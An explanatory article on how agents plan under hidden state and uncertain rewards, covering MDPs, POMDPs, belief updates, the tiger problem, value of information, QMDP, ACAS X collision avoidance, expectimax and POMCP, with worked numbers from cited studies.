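# How artificial agents decide when they cannot see everything and do not know the reward

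## What is hidden from the agent?

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a program or a person. Agents often make decisions in sequence, where each action changes the world and affects later choices. Researchers in artificial intelligence, control engineering and operations research (the mathematics of running factories, fleets and stockrooms) model such problems as decision processes. In the simplest of these models, the agent has a full view of its world and a numerical score for everything it does, but agents in practice rarely have either.

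Suppose a household robot is in the kitchen and cannot see into the living room. Its owner said "tidy up" and left for work. The robot does not know whether there are toys on the living-room floor, or whether tidying includes the half-finished jigsaw on the table. It could find out about the toys by looking through the door, but it could not learn by looking whether its owner wants the jigsaw put away.

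### When the agent sees everything

The standard model for an agent with a full view is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from four parts:

- A set of states. A *state* is everything about the world at one moment that bears on what happens next: where the robot is, how much charge it has, where each object lies.
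- A set of actions, such as driving forward or closing the gripper.
- Transition probabilities, written T(s, a, s′): the chance that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
- A reward function, R(s, a), which scores each state and action. A cost is a negative reward.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, nothing earlier affects the next state or the expected reward. The modeller is mostly responsible for making this assumption hold. If the gripper slips more often when its motor is hot, the state has to include the motor's temperature.

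A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it can be a plain table with one action per state. To compare policies, one needs a score for a whole run and not only for a step. That score is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps the total finite when the rewards never end. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum also equals the expected total reward of an agent whose run ends with probability 1 − γ at every step. When the agent plans only a fixed number of steps ahead (its *horizon*), the rewards can be added without discounting.

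*Decision Processes*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, uses a small MDP to show how future rewards can change the best action. Sam is either healthy or sick, and spends each weekend either partying or relaxing. Partying gives a higher immediate reward, 10 against 7 when healthy and 2 against 0 when sick. But a sick Sam recovers with probability 0.5 after relaxing and only 0.1 after partying. With one weekend left, Sam should party in either state. With an infinite horizon and γ = 0.8, a healthy Sam should still party, but a sick Sam should relax, because relaxing has an expected return of 23.81 and partying 22.0.

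### Why the expected return?

Sam's health depends partly on luck, so a policy determines only how likely each return is. The usual standard ranks policies by their average return, called the *expected return*. Why use the average rather than the worst case or some other measure?

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the most complete answer. It starts with preferences between gambles over courses of events, without assigning any numbers to them. Four conditions on these preferences come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility. The preferences must cover every pair of gambles and contain no cycles. Mixing both gambles in a pair with the same third gamble must not reverse the preference between them. For any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse must be exactly as good. Anyone whose preferences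 meet these conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of some numerical utility.

That number might still depend on the entire past, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Putting the same event before two possible futures must multiply the difference between their values by a factor, called the discount, that depends only on that event. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when a reward for each step and a discount that may vary from event to event can reproduce those preferences.

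There is a real argument for the standard, but it applies only to people whose goals meet the conditions, and some sensible goals don't. "Tidy as much as possible, but keep the expected number of breakages under a limit" can violate two of the conditions. Another difficult case is an owner who wants different cloths for the kitchen and the bathroom but does not care which goes where. Using blue in the kitchen and yellow in the bathroom is fine, and so is the reverse, but using either cloth for both rooms is not. No reward that depends only on the current room and cloth can rank both good policies above both bad ones, because the two good policies together use each of the four room-and-cloth scores once, and so do the two bad ones, which gives both pairs the same total.

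Abel and others proved in 2021 that any finite world of this kind has some set of acceptable policies that no such reward function can distinguish from the rest. Abel and Ho (2026) restate this general theorem in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. In the cloth example, Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth condition. Having the state record which cloth the robot has already used fixes the problem.

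### When the agent sees only part

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, has all the parts of an MDP, but the agent cannot see the state directly. After each action, the agent receives an *observation*, which may be noisy or incomplete. The model therefore also includes a set of possible observations and the probability O(s′, a, o) of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

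Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives two reasons an agent may not know the current state. First, it may sense only part of its surroundings, so that different states look the same. For example, a camera in the kitchen produces the same image whether the living room is clean or messy. Second, its sensor may err, so that the same state gives different readings at different times. Spaan's example is a two-state world with a sensor that is right 80% of the time. The model's observation probabilities represent both kinds of uncertainty.

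POMDPs also let the agent act to gain information. Driving to the doorway uses battery charge but improves the agent's view, and a POMDP can weigh the two without a special category of "looking" actions. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) gives the example of a driverless car at a junction without signals. Slowing down delays the car at first, but it gives the car a chance to learn what the pedestrians intend and may get it across sooner.

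The agent knows its *history*, the sequence of its past actions and observations. A policy for a POMDP is a rule that gives an action for every history or for every *belief*. A belief is a probability distribution over what is hidden, given the history.

The model predates most of its uses in AI. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) set out the general framework, following Åström's 1964 report for IBM's Nordic Laboratory. Operations researchers took it up in the 1970s. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) gave an algorithm for the optimal policy when a limited number of steps remain, and illustrated it with machine maintenance, where wear on the internal parts cannot be seen. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*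 (Sondik, 1978) covered the case with no limit on the number of steps. AI researchers had meanwhile written planners that used logic to reason about what an agent knows but assumed that actions always work as intended. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) brought the operations-research model to AI and gave a faster algorithm. The largest problem it tested had 23 states, 4 actions and 11 observations, and took just under half an hour to solve.

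### Four kinds of ignorance

"The robot doesn't know enough" can mean four things, and it pays to keep them apart.

It may not know the state. The toys on the living-room floor belong here.

An agent may not know the transition probabilities, which describe how the world is likely to respond to its actions. For example, a new robot may not know whether its gripper drops one glass in fifty or one in three. If it knew the rate, it could calculate the risk of dropping a glass.

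The agent may not know the reward function, as in the jigsaw example. The robot could see every object in the house and predict what would happen if it moved any of them, and still not know which result its owner would prefer.

Finally, the agent may not know what reward it received at a given step. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, illustrate this with a plant-watering robot that learns from its owner's approval or from moisture sensors in the soil. When the owner is out and a pot has no sensor, the robot gets no signal, but the plant still thrives or rots. In their model, the agent sees either the true reward or no value at all, and unseen rewards still count fully toward its return.

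Not seeing a reward is different from not knowing the reward function. A robot that knew the function and saw the state could work out any reward it wasn't shown, so a missing reward wouldn't matter. It is a problem for a robot that is still learning what counts as good. An agent can also see every reward without knowing the function behind it. This is usual in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives.

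The standard POMDP covers only uncertainty about the state. Kaelbling and colleagues define the task as planning with "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics" and a reward structure. Lauri and colleagues add that someone has to write these models down, or learn them from data, before planning can start. The agent doesn't need to see its rewards, because it knows the reward function and can average over the states it considers possible. In some versions, including Poole and Mackworth's, the agent does see its rewards, and each reward gives it more information about the state.

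In a standard POMDP, only the state is hidden, and the agent knows the reward function. A robot with a perfect POMDP of the house would therefore know exactly how much its owner cares about the jigsaw. Modellers can include other unknowns, but they have to add them to the state explicitly, for instance as a parameter θ that specifies which of several reward functions is the true one.

### Why the latest observation is not enough

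If the robot knows everything except the state, could it manage with a policy that uses only its current sensor readings?

A standard test of this is the T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that amounts to two corridors, each five cells long. The reward lies north of the junction in one and south in the other. A cue in the starting cell shows which corridor the agent is in, but past that cell the two look identical. The correct turn gives a reward of 4, the wrong turn gives −0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The world has 18 states, but the agent has only five possible observations: the two cues, "corridor", "junction" and "end".

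An agent that remembers the cue always turns correctly and receives its reward after six moves, for a return of 4 × 0.9⁶, or about 2.13. An agent without memory must follow the same rule at both junctions because they give the same observation. If the two corridors are equally likely, any such rule, including tossing a coin, averages (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95 at the turn, or about 1.04 after discounting. *MATE* (2026) uses a variant in which the best policy earns 1.0 and the best policy without memory earns 0.5. Similarly, a household robot that reads a note on the fridge saying which bedroom the laundry belongs in must remember it, because it can't see the fridge from the bedroom doors.

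Losing half is mild. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, prove that confusing just two states can cost an agent any amount whatever. Their example works like a lift between two floors with identical landings. Each ride earns 1, and pressing the button for the floor one is already on costs 1. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

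| Agent | Return |
|---|---|
| Sees which floor it is on | 10 |
| No memory, always presses the same button | −8 at best |
| No memory, tosses a fair coin | 0 on average |
| Remembers its last press and alternates | 8 at worst |

Multiply the stakes by a thousand and every gap grows a thousandfold. One remembered button press recovers nearly everything.

Choosing at random can work better than a fixed choice because an agent that always responds the same way to places that look alike can get stuck forever. Cassandra and colleagues describe a row of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, with the goal at cell 2. The agent starts in one of the other three with equal probability and can see only whether it has reached the goal. It gets stuck against the wall if it always goes right from cell 3, or always goes left from cell 0 or 1. Choosing at random eventually gets it to the goal, in just under three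 moves on average with the best odds of going left or right. An agent that can remember its place in the pattern right, right, left takes two moves on average and never more than three.

Learned memory also helps in larger problems, though some of the evidence is weak. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained three learning algorithms with memory on tasks that included mazes, the game Battleship and simulated walking bodies, with 30 runs of each. All three beat a learner that had only the current observation, but did worse than one that had more information about the state. However, the researchers chose those tasks because extra information helps there. On several older walking tasks, a network with memory but only some of the inputs beat a memoryless network with all of them. Missing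 information can hardly explain the memoryless network's lower score, so a better score on such a task is weak evidence that an agent copes well with a hidden state.

The crudest form of memory is to store the whole history, which gets longer with every step. Spaan explains that an agent that knows the transition and observation probabilities can instead keep only its belief, one probability for each state, and do no worse than if it had remembered everything.

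## How does an agent choose when it knows the reward but not the state?

An agent that keeps a belief about the state has to revise it after every step and then use it to choose an action. Revising the belief takes only Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Choosing the action is harder, because the best action is sometimes one that gives up immediate reward to improve the belief.

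### Updating the belief

Let b(s) be the probability that the agent gives to state s. The agent takes action a and receives observation o. It now needs a new probability b′(s′) for every state s′ it might be in, and Bayes' rule gives

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a) × Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

where the bar means "given". The agent's model contains everything on the right. The chance of observing o in state s′ is O(s′, a, o). The chance of having landed in s′ is T(s, a, s′), averaged over the states the agent might have started from, with b(s) as the weights. So the full update is

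b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator is the same for every s′ and only makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues use the earlier row of four cells as an example, but each move now has a one in ten chance of going the wrong way. The agent moves right twice without finding the goal.

| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 (goal) | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
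| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After moving right, before looking | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After seeing no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After moving right again and seeing no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent would now be certain that it was in cell 3 if its moves were perfectly reliable, but because they aren't, it can never quite rule out the other two cells.

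The update uses only the old belief, the last action and the new observation. The agent can discard the rest of its history because, under the Markov assumption, what happens next depends on the past only through the current state. The history is therefore useful only for what it reveals about the current state, and the belief already contains that. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) counts a summary of the history as sufficient if it gives the same probabilities as the full history for both the current state and the next observation after any action.

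A belief meets both conditions in the standard model. Hauskrecht mentions an exception for systems with delayed observations or actions. If a robot's camera images arrive three steps late, the robot can't interpret them using only a belief about where it is now. It also needs to remember something about where it was.

### Planning over beliefs

Once the agent has a sufficient summary, it can treat the belief itself as the state. The result is an ordinary MDP, called the *belief MDP*, in which the agent always sees the "state" because it computed it. The actions are the same as before. From belief b, action a leads to at most one new belief per observation, each with probability Pr(o | a, b). The reward is the average over the states that the agent considers possible:

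ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

Although ρ assigns reward to beliefs, Cassandra and colleagues explain that an agent can't earn more by choosing to believe it is in a good state, because the update determines what it must believe. As Kaelbling and colleagues make clear, this depends on the model being correct. If the model is wrong, ρ is only the reward the agent expects, which may be far from what it receives.

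The value of a belief, V(b), is the expected return of an agent that starts from b and acts optimally. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(b) = maxₐ [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

where b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. In words, the agent picks the action with the best sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, averaged over what it might observe. There is no separate term for information. An action that improves the agent's view gets its credit through V(b′), because better beliefs allow better choices later.

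An agent that follows the best policy for the belief MDP also acts optimally in the original POMDP. But even a two-state world has infinitely many possible beliefs, so the agent can't fill in a table with one row for each. Exact methods exist, but they take a great deal of computation on larger problems.

### The tiger problem

Cassandra and colleagues introduced a small example that researchers still use. An agent stands in front of two closed doors. There is a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other, with equal probability. The agent has three actions:

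- Open the left door.
- Open the right door.
- Listen, which costs 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time.

The agent receives a reward of 10 for finding the treasure and −100 for finding the tiger. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the game starts again.

If the agent believes with probability p that a door is safe, opening it has an expected immediate reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. With no information p is 0.5, so opening is worth −45. One growl from the left raises the probability that the right-hand door is safe to 0.85. A second growl from the left raises it to

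0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.970

Growls from opposite sides cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters.

| Lead of one side over the other | Belief that the better door is safe | Immediate reward for opening it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 growls | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 growl | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 growls | 0.970 | 6.7 |
| 3 growls | 0.995 | 9.4 |

On immediate reward alone, opening beats listening when 110p − 100 is greater than −1, which means p above 0.9. But the agent should also count what comes afterwards. A worked solution on R-universe, a site for software in the statistics language R, uses a discount factor of 0.75 and finds that the game is worth 1.93 to an agent with no information. The Bellman equation shows where that number comes from:

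- At 0.970, the agent opens the door and the game restarts. This is worth 6.68 + 0.75 × 1.93 = 8.13.
- At 0.85, the agent listens. The next growl agrees with probability 0.745 and takes the belief to 0.970. Otherwise the belief returns to 0.5. Listening is therefore worth −1 + 0.75 × (0.745 × 8.13 + 0.255 × 1.93) = 3.91, while opening is worth −5.05.
- At 0.5, the agent listens, and either growl takes it to 0.85 for one of the doors. This is worth −1 + 0.75 × 3.91 = 1.93, while opening is worth −43.55.

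So the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two growls and then open the other door. An agent can follow this policy by counting growls, without computing a belief. Kaelbling and colleagues found that if listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent should wait for a lead of five instead. Cassandra and colleagues found that as the tiger becomes less dangerous, the agent should listen only once, and eventually not at all.

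The best action also depends on how many actions remain. Suppose the agent has two actions left, with no discounting, and its belief is 0.970. If it opens a door now, it earns 6.7 on average, but then it faces a new tiger with one action left. Its best choice then is to listen, which lowers the total to 5.7. If it listens first and then opens a door if the growl agrees, it earns 6.6 on average. Kaelbling and colleagues found that with two or three actions left, listening first is the best choice at every belief.

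### What is information worth?

The *value of information* is how much the agent's expected return rises because it can learn something before it acts. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem has one action left. With no information, its best choice is to leave both doors shut and listen, for a reward of −1. If it knew where the tiger was, it would earn 10, so complete information is worth 11.

One free growl is worth nothing, because it moves the belief only to 0.85, where opening a door is still a bad bet. The agent leaves the doors shut whichever side the growl came from. Two free growls agree with probability 0.745, and the agent then opens a door for an expected reward of 6.68. If they disagree, it gets −1. The average is 4.72, which is 5.72 better than with no information, and this gain is well above the penalty for listening twice. An agent that valued growls one at a time would never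 give up reward to hear the first.

Information has value only if some possible result would change what the agent does. That is also why its value can't be negative for a single ideal agent, because an agent that gains nothing from an observation can ignore it and carry on as before. The argument can be put in one line. Let Q(b, a) be the expected return from following plan a at belief b, and let bₒ be the belief after observation o. Then

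Σₒ Pr(o) maxₐ Q(bₒ, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₒ Pr(o) Q(bₒ, a) = maxₐ Q(b, a)

On the left, the agent picks the best plan for each observation. In the middle, it has to use one plan for all of them, which can't do better than choosing separately. The equality holds because the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the old one. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the same fact geometrically, as a bowl-shaped graph of V(b) with low values in the middle, where the agent is unsure, and higher ones towards certainty.

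The argument holds only for an ideal agent, which must have a correct model. If the growls were random noise but the agent trusted them at 85%, it would lose reward by listening until it had heard two more growls from one side than the other, and then open a door at an average loss of 45. It would do better if it could not hear the growls at all. The argument also fails when another player can react to what the agent knows, and in some two-player games withholding information helps.

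The observation also has to carry no penalty. Pokharel (2024), in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, uses the same name for the expected return of an information-gathering action minus that of the best alternative. This difference can be negative. In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.75, it is about −1.9 for listening again at a belief of 0.970, because the extra certainty no longer makes up for the listening penalty and the delay.

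One action often both gathers information and does part of the job. Lauri and colleagues describe a robot arm that uses its first few pushes on an irregular object to find the centre of mass, which makes the later pushes work much better.

### Two shortcuts

Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation, so engineers often use methods that need less. The simplest is to find the most likely state and act as if it were certain. This works if one state is far more likely than the rest, or if the same action suits all the likely ones. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that it is not enough in general, because a lost agent may need to ask for directions or read a map, and an agent that treats its best guess as certain has no reason to do either.

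This method performs very badly in the tiger problem. If the agent knew where the tiger was, it should open the other door, so it guesses the tiger's location and opens a door immediately. It loses 45 on average, learns nothing about where the tiger goes next, and guesses again. With a discount factor of 0.75, its expected return is −45/(1 − 0.75), or −180, compared with 1.93 for the best policy.

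A better shortcut is *QMDP*, usually credited to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995), although Cassandra and colleagues had described the rule a year earlier. The designer solves the problem as if the agent could see everything. This gives Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally with a full view. The agent then chooses the action with the highest average Q(s, a), weighted by its belief b(s) in each state, Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a).

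Unlike the most-likely-state rule, QMDP accounts for every state the agent considers possible. But its calculation is correct only if the agent will see the true state after its next action, so it assigns no value to anything the agent might learn. Its estimates can also be too high. Hauskrecht proves that they are never below the true value of a belief, since an agent can't do better with less information.

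Hauskrecht notes that a QMDP agent can gather information, as it does in the tiger problem. With a full view, the agent would earn 10 at every step, for a discounted return of 40. QMDP therefore values listening at −1 + 0.75 × 40 = 29, and opening a door at 110p − 100 + 30, where p is the probability that the tiger is behind the other door. Opening is better only when p is above 0.9, so the agent listens until one side leads by two growls, as it should. But it listens for the wrong reason. QMDP assumes the agent will know the tiger's position after the next step whatever it does, so it chooses listening only because that loses the least reward in the meantime.

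The failure appears when the agent has a fourth action, standing still, which has a reward of 0 and gives no information. QMDP values standing still at 30 and listening at 29, so the agent stands in front of the doors forever and gets 0, although it could get 1.93 by listening. A QMDP agent may gather information by accident, but it never accepts a lower reward to get it.

One possible fix is to keep QMDP's easily computed values but have the agent look one step ahead, considering what it would do after each observation. Hauskrecht tested this in a simulated maze of 20 rooms, where the robot's moves and wall sensors were both unreliable. Looking ahead tended to produce better decisions, but plain QMDP reacted faster. One step isn't always enough, though, and it wouldn't help the agent that can stand still without penalty, because a single growl doesn't change its decision.

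Another fix is to reward the agent for becoming more certain. Melo and Ribeiro (2015) add a term for entropy, a measure of how spread out a belief is, to the rewards in a method like QMDP. Pokharel adds an entropy bonus to a planner that samples possible futures. With unlimited time, that planner would find the value of information without the bonus, but it tends to miss information that becomes useful many steps later.

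Pokharel's test puts the agent in one of two identical-looking hallways. One end has a goal worth 100 and the other has a trap worth −100, and their positions depend on the hallway. Only a detour down a side passage reveals which hallway it is. Without the bonus, the agent never took the detour and averaged a total reward of 4.85 over 100 runs. With the bonus, it averaged 82.35, close to the best possible total of 88.

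The results in a longer hallway were less clear. The bonus raised the undiscounted total from 12.60 to 52.66, but the discounted return, which the agent was meant to maximise, fell from 5.5 to about −0.1. A bonus for certainty is a crude substitute for the value of information, because it rewards the agent for learning things whether or not they would change its next move.

### Avoiding collisions in the air

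QMDP should lose little when observations arrive whatever the agent does. Aircraft collision avoidance comes close to this. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration began to research in 2009. ACAS X is meant to replace TCAS, the system that large airliners carry to warn pilots of nearby aircraft and tell them to climb, descend or level off.

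TCAS makes a single estimate of where each aircraft is, projects its path in a straight line and applies many hand-written rules. ACAS X keeps a belief, in the form of weighted samples of the aircraft's possible positions and velocities, and uses a table to choose its advice. A computer fills in the table beforehand by solving an MDP that allows for uncertainty about how the aircraft will move and how the pilots will respond. Like QMDP, ACAS X applies a solution for known states to a belief. This shortcut probably does little harm here because the tracking system produces a new estimate every second, whatever the pilots have been told to do.

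Holland and colleagues compared the two systems in millions of simulated encounters generated from a model of nine months of US radar data. They counted near collisions, where aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The risk was 3.60% of the risk with no system when aircraft used TCAS and 1.48% when they used ACAS X, a reduction of 58.9% from TCAS. In simulations of more than 100,000 real encounters, ACAS X also issued 28% fewer of the disruptive alerts that tell pilots to climb or descend.

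These improvements are large, but it's unclear how much of them comes from the belief, because ACAS X also replaced the hand-written rules with an optimised table. The developers also used the recorded encounters both to tune the system and to test it, so the figure for disruptive alerts may somewhat overstate the improvement.

Interest in ACAS X grew after a Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided in January 2025. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board showed that the system would have alerted the helicopter's pilots 73 seconds before impact, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site. The board recommended, among other measures, requiring ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS and retrofitting existing ones, according to the aviation outlet AIN (2026). In March 2026 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) summarised a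 bill that would require such upgrades, but its summary still referred to an "anticipated certification timeline".

ACAS X also shows how much work can go into a reward function that the agent "knows". Its designers had to set penalties for near collisions, for each kind of alert and for reversing earlier advice, and they went through nine versions in fifteen months. The first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more of the disruptive ones. This behavior followed from the penalties, so the designers raised the penalties for alerts in general and added one for advice that differed sharply from what the aircraft was already doing.

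## What is expectimax, and what replaces it when the tree grows too large?

ACAS X reads its advice from a table computed in advance. An agent can also plan as it goes. Before each move, it works out what could happen over the next few steps and takes the most promising action, then plans again once it has seen the result. The most thorough way to do this is *expectimax*, which considers every possible future up to some horizon. It takes the maximum over the agent's actions, because the agent chooses those, and the average over chance outcomes.

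### Maximum over actions, average over chance

Let h be the agent's history and m the number of steps left. After action a, the agent receives a percept x, which is an observation together with a reward r. The best expected total reward is

Vₘ(h) = maxₐ Σₓ Pr(x | h, a) [ r + Vₘ₋₁(hax) ]

where hax is the history extended by the new action and percept, and V₀ is 0. This is the Bellman equation for beliefs again, with the history in place of the belief, a limited number of steps and no discounting. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the same quantity as one long line of alternating maxima and sums, for an agent that also has to learn how its world works. Each maximum comes after the percepts that precede it, so the agent can react to whatever it has learned by then.

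Minimax, the standard lookahead for games such as chess, takes the minimum where expectimax takes the average, because an opponent will pick the move that is worst for the agent. An agent that treats chance as an opponent becomes too cautious to act on strong evidence. In the tiger problem, no number of growls proves where the tiger is, so the worst case of opening a door is always −100. With three steps, a minimax agent would listen three times, for a guaranteed total reward of −3.

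Minimax also needs only a ranking of the outcomes, while expectimax depends on their exact values. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were 1,000 instead of 100, the minimax agent would make the same choice. For the expectimax agent, the average result of opening a door after two agreeing growls would change from a gain of 6.7 to a loss of about 20.

### The tiger tree

To keep the tree small, suppose that the tiger game ends when the agent opens a door, and that there is no discounting. With three steps, the agent works out the values from the last step back to the first:

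- **Third step.** If the first two growls agreed, the belief is 0.970 and opening a door is worth 6.68. If they disagreed, the belief is back at 0.5 and the best action is to listen, for −1.
- **Second step.** After one growl the belief is 0.85, and opening a door is worth −6.5. Listening is worth −1 + 0.745 × 6.68 + 0.255 × (−1) = 3.72.
- **First step.** Opening a door is worth −45. Listening is worth −1 + 3.72 = 2.72.

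With a horizon of one step, the best value is −1. With two steps it is −2, because a single growl isn't enough evidence to justify opening either door and the agent loses 1 each time it listens. With three steps it is positive.

In this version of the game, a short horizon doesn't harm the agent's first move, because listening is the best of three poor options. But if the agent can also stand still for a reward of 0, looking only one or two steps ahead makes it stand still forever, which is how QMDP failed. An agent that looks three steps ahead values listening at 2.98 and starts to listen.

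Even looking three steps ahead undervalues the original three-action game. With no limit on the number of steps, the best policy waits until one side leads by three growls, and is worth 5.16.

Veness and colleagues state that computing expectimax directly takes time proportional to the number of action-percept pairs raised to the power of the horizon. If the tiger game continues after a door opens, its 3 actions and 2 observations multiply the number of paths by six at every step. There are 216 paths after three steps, 60,466,176 after ten, and about 3.7 quadrillion after twenty.

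In the tiger problem, ten growls can form 1,024 left-right sequences, but only the number of left growls minus the number of right growls matters, and it can take just 11 values. Larger problems rarely allow this shortcut.

### Estimating the averages

One remedy is to estimate the averages from random samples. The estimate's accuracy depends on how many samples the planner draws and how much the returns vary, not on how many outcomes are possible. Similarly, a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate in a small country as in a large one.

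Kearns, Mansour and Ng's *sparse sampling* algorithm (2002) tries every action at every point in the tree, but draws only a fixed number C of observations for each action. The tree then has on the order of (|A| × C)ᴰ nodes, where |A| is the number of actions and D is the horizon, according to *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016).

In the test problem Laser Tag, a robot with a noisy range finder chases a target around a grid. It has 5 actions and about 1.5 million possible observations, so full expectimax has about 7.5 million branches at the first step alone. Sparse sampling with C = 10 samples per action reduces this to 50. But ten steps still give 50¹⁰ paths, or about 10¹⁷, because the algorithm samples hopeless actions as often as good ones.

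### POMCP

Monte Carlo tree search spends its effort unevenly. It grows a tree of futures from random simulations and sends most of them down the branches that have done well so far. It had already worked well in the board game Go when *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) extended it to hidden states. Their planner, POMCP, keeps its belief as a collection of *particles*, each of which is a complete guess at the state. If 850 of 1,000 particles put the tiger on the left, the belief that it is there is 0.85. Before each move, POMCP repeats four steps until its time runs out:

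1. Pick a particle at random and start a simulation from that state.
2. While the simulated history is already in the tree, choose the action with the highest V(ha) + c√(log N(h) / N(ha)). Here V(ha) is the average return so far from taking a after history h, N(h) is the number of simulations that have reached h, and N(ha) is the number that then took a. A simulator supplies the next state, observation and reward.
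3. At the first history that is not in the tree, add it, and finish the simulation with a simple rule such as choosing actions at random. This is called a *rollout*.
4. Go back along the path, include the new return in each average, and store the simulated state with each history in the tree that the simulation passed through.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average and receives a real observation. POMCP keeps the branch for that action and observation as the new tree, uses the states stored there as the new particles, and discards the rest.

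Each simulation has a definite state, but the tree branches only on the agent's actions and observations. Simulations with the tiger on the left and on the right therefore contribute to the same averages until different growls lead them down different branches. This lets POMCP avoid QMDP's mistaken assumption that the agent will soon know the state.

The square-root term in step 2 is a bonus for actions that the planner has rarely tried. Suppose it has run 100 simulations of the tiger problem. It listened first in 80 of them, for an average return of 1, and opened each door first in 10, for an average of −45. With c = 110, the bonus is 26.4 for listening and 74.6 for each door. The totals are 27.4 and 29.6, so the next simulation opens a door, although opening a door has had a far lower average return. One more failure lowers that door's bonus enough that its total falls below the total for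 listening.

The constant c has to suit the scale of the rewards. In *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021) ran POMCP on 50 sets of 1,000 tiger games and compared its choices with the exact solution. When they gave it the correct reward range of 110, it made no wrong decisions. With a range of 65, about 2% of its decisions were wrong, and with a range of 40, about 24% were. If the bonus is too small, a run of lucky simulations can make the planner settle on an action and stop testing the others.

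### The tests of 2010

Silver and Veness first tested POMCP on RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover must find out which rocks on a grid are worth sampling. A good rock earns 10 and a bad one loses 10, and the rover's sensor gets less reliable with distance. POMCP had one second per move and some hand-written hints about which rocks to prefer. The table compares POMCP with rollouts that used no tree, and with SARSOP, a planner that had about 1,000 seconds to compute a whole policy beforehand.

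| Grid and rocks | States | POMCP | Rollouts only | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 20.71 | 9.46 | 21.39 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 20.01 | 8.70 | 21.56 |
| 15 × 15, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | 15.32 | 7.56 | could not run |

POMCP performed slightly worse than SARSOP where both could run, but it could also handle the largest grid. The exact scores depend on the set-up. When Ye and colleagues ran POMCP again with one second per move, it scored only 16.80, 18.10 and 12.23.

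The other two problems were far too large for earlier planners. In Battleship, which has about 10¹⁸ possible states, the agent fires at ships hidden on a 10 × 10 grid. On average, POMCP sank all the ships more than 50 shots sooner than random firing, and more than 25 shots sooner than random firing that skips squares where no ship can be. But rollouts without the tree did almost as well.

In a partially observable version of Pac-Man, the player senses walls, food and ghosts only nearby or in a straight line. The game has about 10⁵⁶ states, which POMCP could handle because it never had to list them. The tree made more difference in this game. POMCP averaged a total reward of 260 without hints and over 300 with them, compared with 130 and 230 for rollouts alone. In both games, POMCP ran at most about 100,000 simulations per move, which took on the order of a second.

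Silver and Veness also prove that POMCP's values converge to the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows, if the horizon is finite and the belief is correct. Ye and colleagues designed a tiny problem to show that this can take a very long time. A person stands at one end of a dark bridge with ten positions and can step forward, step back or call for rescue. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the last step off the far end, which gives 0. Calling for rescue gives −20 at the start and 1 less for each position further along.

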